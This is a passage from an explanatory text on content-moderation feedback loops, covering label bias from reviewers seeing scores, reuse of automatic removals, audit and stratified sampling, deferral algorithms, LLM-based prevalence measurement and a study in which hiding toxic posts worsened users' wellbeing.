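A reviewer's label is independent of the filter only if the reviewer would have given the same label without seeing the score. Suppose 1,000 posts are displayed with a score of 0.35, and half of them violate the rules. Reviewers who didn't see the score would mark 500 as violations. If reviewers instead clear half of the posts because the score is low, they will mark only about 250. The next version of the filter, trained on these labels, then gives such posts a score of 0.25, which is below the review threshold, so reviewers stop seeing them.

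It isn't clear how often this happens. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) built a tool, described in *Venire*, that predicts how each of a Reddit community's volunteer moderators would judge a comment. They warn that moderators could follow the predictions and stop contributing their own judgements. Six moderators tried the tool on real cases. Most described using its predictions to decide whether to ask colleagues for a vote, and some made a point of reaching their own view first. But one said they would probably go with the model when they were unsure and its prediction seemed certain. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that people may also be swayed without noticing.

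Many cases are doubtful, so a moderator's own judgment can influence the outcome. In two earlier studies that Koshy and colleagues cite, moderators who judged old Reddit comments disagreed with the original outcome in 26% and 28% of cases. Moderators also choose which cases to take, so an especially patient moderator may decide most of the difficult ones. A test on held-out records can't detect the resulting bias, because the same choices produced those records.

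*The Gray Area* (2026), a study of 4.3 million moderation actions on Reddit, excluded data from after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 in case language models had changed how moderators behaved. The study doesn't show that such a change occurred.

### Automatic removals reused as labels

When a filter removes a post without review, the record contains only the filter's own decision. A later version trained on that record as if a person had checked it will learn to repeat the decision, including any mistakes. Appeals correct only some of these records.

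The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) shows how far one mistake can spread. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that resembled the national police crest but showed three officers beating a person on the ground. A reviewer wrongly added the cartoon to one of Meta's databases of fingerprints, which the company calls matching banks. This bank was for material linked to criminal organisations, and Meta's procedure required two reviewers to agree before adding a picture.

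In January 2022, 16 months after the user posted the cartoon, Meta's software matched it and removed it. By then the post had received three views and no reports. The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, against inciting violence. The software also removed the picture from other accounts. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals, yet the picture stayed in the bank. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but nobody had acted on it a month later, when the Board took up the case. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties that came with them only after that. Meta didn't allow the Board to publish the total number of removals.

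A matching bank applies past decisions without learning from them, so the case doesn't show a classifier getting worse through training. But a classifier trained on Meta's removals during that period could have received many copies of the cartoon labeled as violations, and the 210 successful appeals would have corrected only some of those labels.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta said that some of its teams already had an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops action against a picture after a few successful appeals until someone reviews it again. The company expected more teams to adopt it. Meta refused to publish error rates for its banks, saying the figures would be confusing without context.

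Labels from language models carry a similar risk. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compared labels from several language models with people's ratings of comments on news articles. Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, flagged 22.3% of 1.25 million comments as toxic. Its labels agreed only weakly with the human ones (kappa 0.25). It flagged 65% of the comments that people considered toxic, but also 19% of the rest. These rates imply that people considered only about 7.6% of the comments toxic and agreed with roughly one in five of Haiku's flags. A filter trained on Haiku's labels would therefore learn a rate of toxicity about three times as high as the rate in people's ratings. Some of the disagreement is only about how bad a comment must be to count as toxic, since Haiku applied its own standard.

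### Authors who change their wording

Commenters respond to the filter too. Pagan and colleagues call a loop adversarial if people react strategically to get better decisions. They distinguish people who really change from people who change only what the system can observe, such as students who prepare for an admissions test without becoming better qualified. After a deletion, a commenter may stop making threats or rephrase them so that the filter misses them. The Facebook study of deleted comments couldn't separate these two responses.

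If 10,000 of the invented platform's 60,000 familiar violations switch to coded wording after the retraining, the filter catches 90% of the remaining 50,000 and none of the 50,000 coded ones. True recall falls from 54% to 45%, and removals fall from 54,000 to 45,000 a day even though people post as many violations as before.

The switch also affects people who use the coded words innocently. If the platform bans the words, it will remove 40,000 harmless posts a day along with the violations, and authors who want to evade the filter will probably move to new words.

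### How the ranker and the filter interact

The filter determines which posts the ranker can learn from. Suppose four versions of a video get engagement from 2%, 4%, 8% and 12% of viewers, and only the last breaks the rules. If the platform removes that version at upload, the ranker gets no engagement data on it. The 8% version, just inside the rules, now has the highest predicted engagement and goes to the top of the feed. The example applies to real feeds only if engagement rises as posts get closer to breaking the rules, as Zuckerberg claimed with little published evidence.

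The ranker then collects more data on the posts it has put at the top. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that users give feedback only on recommended items. Adding this feedback to the training data makes the data less representative, and adding it to the test data makes the problem harder to detect.

The ranker also influences the filter. A violating post near the bottom of the feed may go unreported and be recorded as clean. If the ranking formula includes the filter's score, as Meta's does in some form, the ranker also fails to demote a post whose score wrongly drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

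On the invented platform, the retraining raises the number of missed violations from 38,000 to 46,000 a day (21%). At 100 views each, these posts get 4.6 million views. If the ranker also learns to predict high engagement for coded posts and shows them to 50% more people, the total reaches 6.6 million, 74% more than before the retraining.

The earlier experiments on angry tweets and toxic wording support parts of this account. But neither covered several rounds of retraining for both a filter and a ranker, so the combined effect is still an inference. In the browser-extension experiment, the platforms' rankers didn't appear to adjust when users stopped seeing toxic posts, but 391 people were far too few to affect how a platform trains its ranker for everyone.

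Removing violating posts could even make the ranker less likely to promote the ones the filter misses. If the ranker has no engagement data on a type of post, it may underestimate how popular such a post would be.

### Inherited and amplified bias

A filter inherits bias if it reproduces a slant in its labels, and amplifies bias if its decisions are more slanted than the labels were. Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017), in *Like trainer, like bot?*, looked for inherited bias using 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, each rated for toxicity by ten people. They trained ten classifiers on men's ratings, ten on women's and ten on a balanced mix, then tested them on new comments.

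| Classifiers trained on | Share of comments men found toxic that they caught | Share of comments women found toxic that they caught |
|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 46% | 42% |
| Women's ratings | 47% | 43% |

Training the classifiers on men's or women's ratings made almost no difference, but using men's or women's ratings as the correct answers made a difference of four points. This may be because women agreed with one another slightly less than men did, which makes their ratings harder to predict. Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false alarms by women's standards, but their figures show more misses and similar rates of false alarms. They don't conclude that moderation software is sexist. They also didn't train the classifiers repeatedly, so their experiment didn't test for amplification.

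Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, did study repeated training. In each round, a model trains on all the data so far, and then people label m new examples and the model labels k more. They prove that the bias the loop adds can never exceed:

δ × (m + k)/m

Here δ is the most that one round of training can exaggerate the bias in the data. If δ is 2 percentage points and people label 1,000 of every 5,000 new examples, the limit is 10 points. The limit falls to 4 points if people label half of the new examples, and there is no limit if they label none.

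A model keeps δ small if its labels occur in the same proportions as those in its training data. Suppose two-thirds of a set of indistinguishable photographs show nurses and one-third show doctors. A model that always picks the likelier answer labels every new photograph "nurse", so the next round's data contain too many "nurse" labels. A model that picks "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time is wrong more often about individual photographs but preserves the proportions. A filter with a threshold behaves like the first model. It labeled all 80,000 coded posts "clean", although each had a 10% chance of being a violation.

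Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory in three settings:

- **Computer-generated images of animals and objects.** Half of the images showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of new examples, the share it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points, and its overall accuracy had improved.
- **Photographs of people's activities.** In activities where about 70% of the people were women, the first model already labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds the figure was 97%, or 95% if people labelled half of the new examples.
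- **Generated text.** The share of toxic sentences stayed at 14.5% when the model sampled its words at random and fell to 11.5% when it searched for the likeliest sentence. The search method also more than doubled the number of quotation marks, which exceeded the predicted limit.

None of these experiments used moderation data, and moderation rarely meets the proof's conditions. The examples that people label must be a random sample, but reviewers mostly see posts that the filter or a user has flagged. The mix of posts must also stay the same, but people who post change their wording. An auditor applying the formula should therefore count only randomly chosen posts in m. If these make up 100 of every 5,000 new labels, the multiplier is 50, and a δ of 2 points gives a limit of 100 points, which offers no protection.

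*Case as Judge* (2026) tests a moderation system that judges each post by comparing it with a library of 40,000 past cases. When the most common label in the library had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the lowest recall for any label was 51.4%, compared with 76.6% when all labels had equal numbers. The invented platform's records are almost as uneven, with 54,000 familiar violations and 8,000 coded ones. When near-duplicates filled half of the library, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 83.8% to 76.3%. Records full of copies of one removed picture could have a similar effect. The study changed the library directly and didn't let the system add its own decisions, so it shows how skewed records affect a filter, but not that a filter skews its own records.

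### When a loop is harmless or corrects itself

Pagan and colleagues point out that there is no model loop if a post and its label enter the training data regardless of what the filter decided. Reusing a filter's decisions is also fairly safe when they are almost always right, as they are for exact copies of a picture that several people have checked.

Retraining can correct a filter's mistakes if reviewers see the posts it scored wrongly. If the retrained filter had given coded posts a score of 0.4, reviewers would have seen at least some of them and marked half as violating, and the next version would have moved towards the correct score of 0.5. A careful reviewer who sees a false alarm labels it correctly, but a post the filter misses gets no label unless somebody reports it. Filters that send too much to reviewers therefore tend to improve, while filters that send too little can stay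 wrong indefinitely. When posts are removed automatically, false alarms aren't corrected this way because no reviewer sees them.

Feedback loops can also reduce an initial bias. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a recommender initially underestimated one group's interest in an item. Users' clicks gradually corrected the estimate, and the bias was gone after 50,000 steps. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) continues this work and reports that retraining made the data representative of one group after very few steps but took much longer for the other. A platform that waits for a loop to correct the bias may leave the second group with a worse filter for a long time.

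A filter can also learn from past decisions without missing the same kinds of posts. Majumdar and colleagues showed general-purpose AI models typical examples of posts that Bluesky had labelled, and ten safe posts. The three models they report on then caught between 88% and 98% of the unsafe posts that Bluesky had missed in the sample of lookalikes, and between 63% and 81% of their flags were correct. The models had broad knowledge from earlier training, which a small classifier lacks. The safe examples also came from verified organisations such as news media and universities, so the models were not shown missed violations as examples of safe posts.

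## Collecting labels that do not depend on the filter

The researchers who studied Bluesky could tell how much its records had missed only because they read unlabelled posts themselves. A platform can do the same with an audit sample.

### The audit sample

Suppose staff on the invented platform draw 10,000 of the day's 10 million posts at random, before the filter acts, and reviewers label them without seeing the filter's scores. At a base rate of 1%, they should find about 100 violating posts. If the filter flags 62 of these, its recall is about 62%. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way because the estimate depends on only about 100 violating posts. Halving the margin would take a sample of 40,000 posts.

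Each post had a 1 in 1,000 chance of entering the sample, so each sampled post has a weight of 1,000, meaning it represents 1,000 posts on the platform. Of the 38 violating posts that the filter missed, 32 use coded wording, which suggests that the filter misses about 32,000 such posts a day. Allowing for chance, the true number is probably between 21,000 and 43,000.

The weights matter in training too. In the earlier example of a filter that learns from its own records, the records listed 8,000 of 80,000 coded posts as violating, when the true number was 40,000. If staff only correct the 32 wrong labels found in the audit, the recorded share rises from 10% to 10.04%. They should instead replace the "clean" labels on posts that nobody read with the unflagged posts from the audit sample, each given a weight of 1,000. The 8,000 violations that the filter caught and the 32 × 1,000 that it missed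 then add up to 40,000, half of all coded posts.

The drawback is that training now depends heavily on 32 posts. A standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With 8,000 posts weighted at 1 and 32 weighted at 1,000, the 8,032 examples are equivalent to only about 50 equally weighted ones. Pooling ten days of samples would raise this to about 500.

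The audit sample can also be used to compare two versions of a filter. The retrained version in the earlier example had a recall of 54%, and two separate samples of this size would be too small to reliably detect the difference between that and 62%. But when both versions score the same 10,000 posts, the old one catches 8 coded violations that the new one misses, and the new one catches none that the old one misses. If the versions were equally good, all 8 differences would favor the same version less than 1% of the time.

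Reviewers' mistakes can badly distort the estimate. If they wrongly mark just 1% of the 9,900 posts that break no rules, they add 99 false violations to the 100 real ones. The filter flagged hardly any of those 99, so nearly all of them look like misses, and measured recall falls from 62% to 31%. Two more reviewers should check every post that the first one marks. That takes only about 400 extra reviews, and if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a majority vote removes all but about two of the false violations.

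### Sampling rare harms

Random sampling works poorly for rare harms. If 2,000 of the 10 million posts contain threats, a random sample of 10,000 will include two of them on average and has a 14% chance of including none. Meta often finds too few examples of the rarest violations of its rules to estimate their prevalence, so it publishes only an upper limit.

Stratified sampling divides posts into groups and samples some groups at a higher rate than others. Suppose the 100,000 posts with the highest scores contain 1,500 of the threats, the other 9.9 million contain 500, and reviewers label 5,000 posts from each group. They will find about 75 threats in the high-scoring group. Each counts as 20, because reviewers labeled one in 20 of those posts, which gives the correct total of 1,500. In the low-scoring group they will probably find none, but finding even one would add 1,980 to the estimate.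 The estimate is right on average, and its standard error, which measures how much it varies by chance, is about 1,000. A simple random sample of 10,000 posts would have a standard error of about 1,400 and would need to be twice as large to do as well.

The best way to divide the labels depends on their purpose. For the most precise estimate of the total, reviewers should label about 8,500 posts from the low-scoring group, where most of the uncertainty lies. This reduces the standard error to about 830. If the platform mainly wants training examples, reviewers should concentrate on the high-scoring group.

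Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the estimate stays unbiased even if the software that forms the strata is inaccurate or unfair, because people assign the final labels. Poor software only means they have to label more posts. In simulations with 1.7 million comments from news sites, stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by between zero and one half, depending on the choice of strata. The filter in these simulations, a list of ten keywords, classified nearly 95% of comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

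Wei and colleagues also sampled comments from six Reddit communities, where stratifying reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%. They estimated that moderators removed 10% of violating comments in r/politics and 84% in r/legaladvice. But they counted every removed comment as violating, so the true figures are probably lower.

### What a hidden post can still reveal

Unlike a court deciding on bail, a platform can get the missing label for a post while keeping it hidden. Exploration (handling some cases differently to learn from them) therefore does not have to expose users to harmful posts, although it does expose reviewers.

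A label doesn't show how far a removed post would have spread or whom it would have harmed. For mild offences, such as spam, a platform could find out by publishing a random share of the posts that score just above its removal threshold. Doing this with threats would be indefensible, so the platform would have to estimate their spread from similar posts that the filter missed, but the filter may have missed those posts because they were unusual. Random audits also miss bullying that only the target can recognise.

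### Learning to defer

Nearly all the posts in a random sample are harmless, so reviewers learn little from most of the labels. Research on learning to defer studies how software can choose which cases to pass to people. Lykouris and Weng, whose rule for busy review queues came up earlier, also model how the software learns. Each review decides what happens to a post and produces a label. The software gets labels only for posts it sends to the queue, and they arrive late when the queue is long.

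The software sorts posts into types and estimates, for each type, the average harm per post from leaving them all up and the average value lost per post from removing them all. Without a review, it would choose the option with the smaller loss, so a review can save that loss. Suppose a violating post does 1 unit of harm an hour, a harmless one does 1 unit of good, and both attract views for 20 hours. If half the posts of a type are violating, either option loses an average of 0.5 units an hour, or 10 over the post's life. If 90% are violating, removing them all loses only 2 per post. In its simplest form, the rule sends a post to reviewers if the smaller loss exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With five of each type waiting, it would send a new post of the first type but not one of the second.

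These losses are unknown at the start, so the software uses the highest loss consistent with the labels so far, which sends more of the poorly understood posts to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng show that this isn't enough, because it ignores how a post's label would improve later decisions. They therefore add a priority queue for types of post where the labels don't yet show whether removal is better than leaving posts up. That queue holds at most one post at a time so that these reviews don't crowd out others.

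They prove a limit on the algorithm's average regret, which is its extra loss per period compared with a benchmark that knows the losses in advance and has the same reviewers. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is:

√(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T

Here K is the number of types, ℓ is the longest time a post attracts views and T is the number of periods. The second term is the regret from having to learn the losses, and it shrinks towards zero as T grows. The first term remains even when all the losses are known, because posts still have to wait for review. If ℓ becomes 100 times as long, the first term grows only tenfold, whereas the regret from relying on software alone or people alone can grow a hundredfold.

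The proof assumes that reviewers are perfect and that the mix of harmful and harmless posts within each type stays the same. Users who switch to coded wording break the second assumption. The algorithm could also fail if a platform started it with old records. If 72,000 of 80,000 coded posts already had "clean" labels, the estimates would look precise but be wrong, and the software might send few coded posts to reviewers.

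A platform that uses a language model as its first reviewer has a similar problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a model whose answers come with a confidence level, such as how many of several attempts agree. The system has to learn from experts' reviews how accurate the model is at each level. Suppose the system should consult an expert whenever accuracy is below 80%. At one level the true accuracy is 70%, but the first five answers that experts check are right by chance. A system that uses the simple average will estimate 100%, accept every later answer at that level and never receive a label that could correct the estimate.

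Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses the lowest plausible accuracy instead. If the system expects 50,000 queries, five correct answers out of five give an estimate of only 7%, and the model would need 60 correct answers in a row to pass 80%. The threshold falls as the queue grows, because each extra review then causes more delay. At worst, total regret grows roughly with √(KT), where K is the number of confidence levels and T is the number of queries, so average regret per query shrinks towards zero as T grows. If no level's accuracy is close to a threshold, total regret grows only with the logarithm of T.

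Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on mathematics problems and medical exam questions, not on moderation. They also assumed that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy at each level never changes. Once the system accepts answers at some level, it collects few or no more labels there, so it could miss a later drop in accuracy. A platform that uses either method therefore still needs a small random audit.

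### Recording where labels come from

For each label, the platform should store the date, who or what produced it, which version of the rules applied, how likely the post was to be selected and whether the reviewer saw a score. A record marked only "reviewed" is too vague, since language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests by June 2026. These fuller records let staff keep automatic decisions out of the training data and find every label from a reviewer or model that later proves unreliable. Staff should treat an automatically removed post as unlabelled until a person has checked it, unless it matches a picture that several people have already judged.

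A post's second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision. If three reviewers each misjudge one post in ten independently, the majority decision is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the second reviewer sees the first decision and copies it half the time, and a third reviewer settles any disagreement, the final decision is wrong 6.4% of the time.

Even independent reviewers can share a bias. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines*, study systems in which the same people judge the difficult cases and supply the training labels. In their example, each reviewer is always right about one group's posts and guesses on the other's. If 80% of reviewers guess on posts in a dialect and 20% guess on the rest, reviewers on average judge 60% of dialect posts and 90% of the others correctly. They prove that this 30-point gap doesn't shrink if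 the system treats its own combined verdicts as the truth, because training then rewards agreement with the majority. They suggest matching posts with suitable reviewers from the start, which here would mean people who speak the dialect.

### Using appeals

A platform can estimate how many wrongful removals go unappealed by checking a random sample of uncontested removals. Suppose it removes 10,000 posts, 2,000 authors appeal, and 800 win. Staff then check a random 400 of the 8,000 uncontested removals and find 20 mistakes. Each removal in the sample represents 20, so the 20 mistakes represent about 400 wrongful removals. Adding the 800 successful appeals gives an estimated 1,200, or 12% of all removals. Applying the 40% success rate of appeals to every removal would have greatly overstated the problem, and counting only successful appeals would have missed a third of it. The random check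 also provides labels for posts in languages whose writers rarely appeal.

The reasons users give for an appeal can be as useful as its outcome. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) says users added context to about 82% of appeals in one month. If a reviewer restores a post because the author explains that it quotes a film, the platform should store the explanation with the label. Otherwise the next filter may learn that the same words are harmless in every context.

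A restored post or a cleared record doesn't always mean that the original decision was wrong. Meta also restores posts when circumstances change. Meta reported that, in the first half of 2025, it removed more than two million strikes from the accounts of people who had completed a short course on its rules, though they may well have broken those rules.

The record should also state who or what decided each appeal, since Constantin reports that users who appeal a wrongful ban by Meta's AI often reach only AI systems, not a person.

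### Old labels and protected tests

Labels go out of date when the rules change. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove posts about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa when they also contained signs of a threat, so earlier labels follow a different rule. Staff can relabel a few hundred old posts of each kind under the current rules and retire the whole group if many of the labels change. They should do the same when slang changes meaning.

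Some audit posts should go into a test set that the people training the filter can't see or use. Repeated testing on the same posts makes results look better than they are. If a team tests 20 versions on the same 100 violating posts, and each version has a true recall of 62%, the best one could appear to reach about 71% by luck. The inflation would be smaller if the versions tend to catch the same posts. A separate team should hold the test set, run only the final candidate on it, refresh it regularly and remove copies of its posts from the training data.

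### When the measurement changes

An audit can show a change even when users see exactly as many violating posts as before. Meta has repeatedly attributed increases in prevalence at least partly to better labelling:

| Meta's report | What appeared to rise | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Better training helped reviewers recognise violations |
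| August 2025 | Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram | Better measurement, with no actual increase in views |
| December 2025 | Nudity and violent content on both platforms, and bullying on Facebook | Largely changes in reviewers' training and workflows |
| March 2026 | Nudity and sexual activity on Instagram | Changes in reviewers' training and workflows |

These explanations are plausible, but they also mean the earlier figures were too low. If better labelling caused all of the last increase, for example, reviewers had been missing about a third of the views they now count as violating.

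A platform can separate the two causes by having newly trained reviewers relabel an old sample. Suppose reviewers originally found 65 violating views in a sample of 100,000, and find 95 in the same sample after the training. If they then find 100 in a new sample of the same size, 30 of the 35 extra views come from the change in labelling, and at most 5 reflect a change in what users saw. None of the four reports includes this comparison.

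### Measuring prevalence with AI

The overview of Meta's report for the first half of 2026 doesn't say whether the company has begun to measure prevalence with AI, as it had planned.

Pinterest, where users collect and share images, has measured prevalence this way every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The company samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then uses weights to correct the resulting bias. Compared with sampling by views alone, this raised the share of violating posts in the samples six- to elevenfold. A language model labels the posts at about 5% of the cost of human review. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so counting reports would have given a different result.

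The model's false alarms matter most when violations are rare. If the true prevalence is θ, the model recognises a share r of violating views and wrongly marks a share f of the rest, it will measure:

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

With θ at 0.1%, r at 90% and f at 0.1%, the result is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. A method called the Rogan–Gladen correction reverses the calculation:

θ = (measured prevalence − f)/(r − f)

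This correction gives the right answer only if staff know r and f well. Suppose people check 5,000 harmless posts and find that the model wrongly marked 5. The true f could plausibly be from 0.03% to 0.23%, so the corrected prevalence could be from zero to about 0.18%. Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and applies the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

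It is worse if the measuring model makes the same mistakes as the filter. After the retraining in the earlier example, the filter misses all coded violations. Suppose the measuring model can't recognise them either. When it labels the 10,000 audit posts, it finds only the 60 violations with familiar wording. The filter caught 54 of these, so the measured recall is 90%, while the true figure is 54%. Shared errors can also hide wrongful removals, because the measuring model will label the same harmless posts as violations.

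To reveal this, people can label a random 2,000 of the 10,000 posts without seeing the model's answers. They should find about 20 violations, including 8 coded posts that the model labeled harmless. Each of the 8 represents 5,000 posts, so together they account for the missing 40,000. The people and the model would still agree on 99.6% of the posts, so staff have to examine the violations separately. The subsample must be random because people who checked only posts that the model flagged or classified with low confidence would never see the violations it labeled harmless with high confidence.

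Pinterest sends a random part of its daily sample to people for this purpose and records which model, prompt and policy version produced each label. It keeps the labelling model separate from the models that enforce its rules, and doesn't act against posts based on these labels. This separation makes shared errors less likely but can't rule them out, since two models may have learned from similar data. Dobi and colleagues work at Pinterest and keep the actual prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how accurate they are. Meta says its own experts remain in charge of measuring performance. It could make its figures easier to trust by publishing how often its measuring model disagrees with people.

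### A checklist for retraining

| Check before retraining | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Label a new random audit sample without showing scores | Removals fall while the estimated number of missed violations rises |
| Run the old and new versions on the same audit posts | The new version misses a kind of violation that the old one caught |
| Count the training labels by source | A growing share comes from automatic decisions, or from posts that nobody read |
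| Repeat some reviews without showing the first decision | Reviewers agree much less often than when they can see it |
| Check a random sample of removals that nobody appealed | Mistakes are concentrated among people who rarely appeal |
| Relabel some old posts under the current rules | Many of the labels change |
| Run the final candidate on the protected test set | It does much worse than in the training team's own tests |
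| Relabel an old prevalence sample after changing reviewers' training or the measuring model | The same posts produce a different prevalence |
| Have people label a random part of the measuring model's sample | They find violations that both the filter and the measuring model missed |

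## Measuring whether users are better off

A filter can pass all these checks, and a ranking target can match what people say about individual posts, without making users better off. To measure this, a platform or an outside researcher has to change the feed for some people, leave it alone for others, and ask both groups how they are doing.

### What a sound test needs

Comparing people who happen to have different feeds can mislead, because the groups may have differed from the start. Lonely people may spend more time online, for example, and people who hate arguments may choose calmer feeds. If researchers assign feeds at random, the groups differ at the start only by chance. Researchers should then compare people by the group they were assigned to, including those who uninstalled the software after a day. If a new feed makes some people so miserable that they leave, dropping them from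 the data can make the feed look harmless.

The researcher also has to choose the main outcome before seeing any results. Suppose a new feed has no effect, and a researcher tests it on 20 unrelated outcomes, such as sleep, anger and trust. At the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Many researchers therefore publish their plan in advance, which they call preregistration.

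*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new feed algorithm, which is longer than most experiments last.

Any change to a feed can annoy people simply by disrupting it. If people feel worse after software hides toxic posts, the cause may be gaps in their conversations rather than the lack of toxicity. A good test therefore includes a comparison group that loses a similar number of posts at random. Differences in loading speed can also distort the comparison, so Stray and colleagues sent the control group's feeds through the same server as everyone else's, with the same half-second delay.

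### How many people it takes

Researchers usually state effects on well-being in standard deviations (SD). On the depression questionnaire in the toxicity experiment described below, one SD was about 5.4 points out of 24, so an effect of 0.03 SD is about 0.16 points.

An average rise of 0.16 points, a change no individual would notice, could also mean that 97% of users stayed the same and about 3% got worse by five points, roughly the distance between mild and moderate symptoms. On a platform with 100 million users, 3% is three million people.

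To detect an effect of d SD, a study with two equal groups needs this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − r²)/d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. The correlation between people's answers before and after the change is r. If answers hardly vary over time, r is close to 1, and a survey at the start removes most of the noise. The totals for both groups together are:

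| Effect | No survey at the start | Survey at the start, r = 0.7 | Survey at the start, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 1,400 | 710 | 270 |
| 0.03 SD | 35,000 | 17,800 | 6,600 |

Detecting an effect one-fifth the size requires 25 times as many people. The table counts only those who complete the final survey, so a study must recruit more people than it lists. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 people who installed their software, 3,739 completed the final survey.

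### Hiding toxic posts

In July 2026, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues published an experiment on hiding toxic posts, and the result surprised them. They recruited Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For a randomly chosen 60% of participants, the extension hid posts and comments that at least a third of readers would probably find toxic (a score above 0.33). For half of these people, it also hid text that portrayed opponents as inferior or less than human, but this extra filtering made no clear difference to the results. The other 40% were the control group. The extension hid random posts for half of them and nothing for the other half.

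The researchers ran the experiment during the 2024 presidential campaign and again in the summer of 2025, with similar results. Toxic material made up 7.75% of what the control group saw and 0.05% of what the treated group saw. After six weeks, 664 people had used the extension and completed two standard questionnaires, one on anxiety and one on depression. Compared with the control group, the treated group's symptoms had become worse:

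| Outcome | Effect of hiding toxic posts |
|---|---|
| Combined symptoms of anxiety and depression | +0.15 SD (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.25) |
| Anxiety | +0.7 points out of 21 |
| Depression | +0.9 points out of 24 |
| Share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either | +12.1 percentage points |
| Loneliness | +0.34 SD |

The 12.1-point increase depends on rescaling the depression score to match a longer questionnaire. Without the rescaling, the increase is 9.3 points. A survey at twelve weeks still found an effect of 0.13 SD, but the estimate was less precise because more people had dropped out.

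Hiding random posts had no such effect. People who had random posts hidden reported 0.08 SD fewer symptoms than people who had nothing hidden, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison is imperfect because the extension hid 6% of content for the random group and 8.3% for the treated group. But the data rule out an increase in symptoms of more than about 0.08 SD from random hiding, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the result.

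Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the main reason is a loss of social connection. A rude post from a friend still shows what the friend cares about and that other people are taking part. A person whose feed hides such posts may feel left out of a conversation others are still having. Treated participants also rated their own qualities less favourably compared with other people's, perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour to compare themselves with. This second result does not hold after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

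The differences between platforms fit the explanation. The estimated increase in symptoms was 0.17 SD for Facebook and 0.21 SD for X. On both platforms, people often follow friends and familiar accounts. The estimate was 0.01 SD for Reddit, which groups posts by topic. The effect was also larger for people who saw more posts from ordinary accounts than from celebrities, organisations and other large accounts.

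Politics may also help explain why symptoms rose. The increase was 0.19 SD among Democrats and 0.16 SD among Republicans, but only 0.03 SD among independents. Of the toxic political posts in partisans' Facebook feeds, 48% favoured the user's own side, 11% favoured the other and the rest were unclear. The filter may therefore have hidden many posts that supported the user's own side. But only about 9% of toxic posts on Facebook and 25% to 34% on X were political, so politics can't be the whole explanation.

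The evidence for loneliness is weaker than the evidence for symptoms. The researchers added the loneliness questions after seeing the first round's results, so the 0.34 SD estimate comes from only 171 people in the second round. Participants in the first round answered the questions only at twelve weeks, when the difference was 0.07 SD and not significant. Combining the two rounds gives 0.21 SD. The survey also omitted, by mistake, the planned question about feeling isolated, leaving two of the original three.

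The sample was small for the main result too. The researchers had planned to enrol about 2,600 people but enrolled 1,394, and fewer than half of those entered the analysis. People dropped out of both groups at similar rates, which is reassuring, though different kinds of people may still have left each group. A study this size has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is 0.14 SD or larger. Only estimates above 0.10 SD counted as significant, so if the true effect were 0.08 SD, the study would have had to overestimate it to find a significant result.

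The analysis also departed from the preregistered plan in several ways, such as leaving out people who never used the extension after joining. The planned analysis gives 0.14 SD with those people included and 0.12 SD without them, so these choices didn't create the effect.

An increase of 0.15 SD is large for such a subtle change. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues compare it with a trial in which access to a mindfulness app improved mental health by 0.46 SD after four weeks. By that comparison, the harm from hiding rude posts would be about a third the size of the app's benefit, even though treated participants were no more likely than others to report that their social media had changed. Another team should repeat the experiment with several thousand people before any platform relies on this estimate.

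The result is also weak evidence about the effects of removing posts that break a platform's rules. The extension hid about one item in twelve, far more than the 1% of posts that break the rules on the invented platform. Most insults that a third of readers dislike are probably allowed. The finding is more relevant to a platform that wants to reduce legal but unpleasant posts.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reject the conclusion that platforms should stop moderating. They measured the effect on readers, not on the targets of abuse or on violence offline. They estimate the harm to each reader at about $158 over six weeks, but warn against subtracting that figure from the benefits to other people. They also note that the extension didn't work on phones and the experiment lasted only weeks. They suggest, but didn't test, covering toxic posts with a warning, letting users set their own threshold,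 or moderating friends' posts more lightly than those of public figures.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

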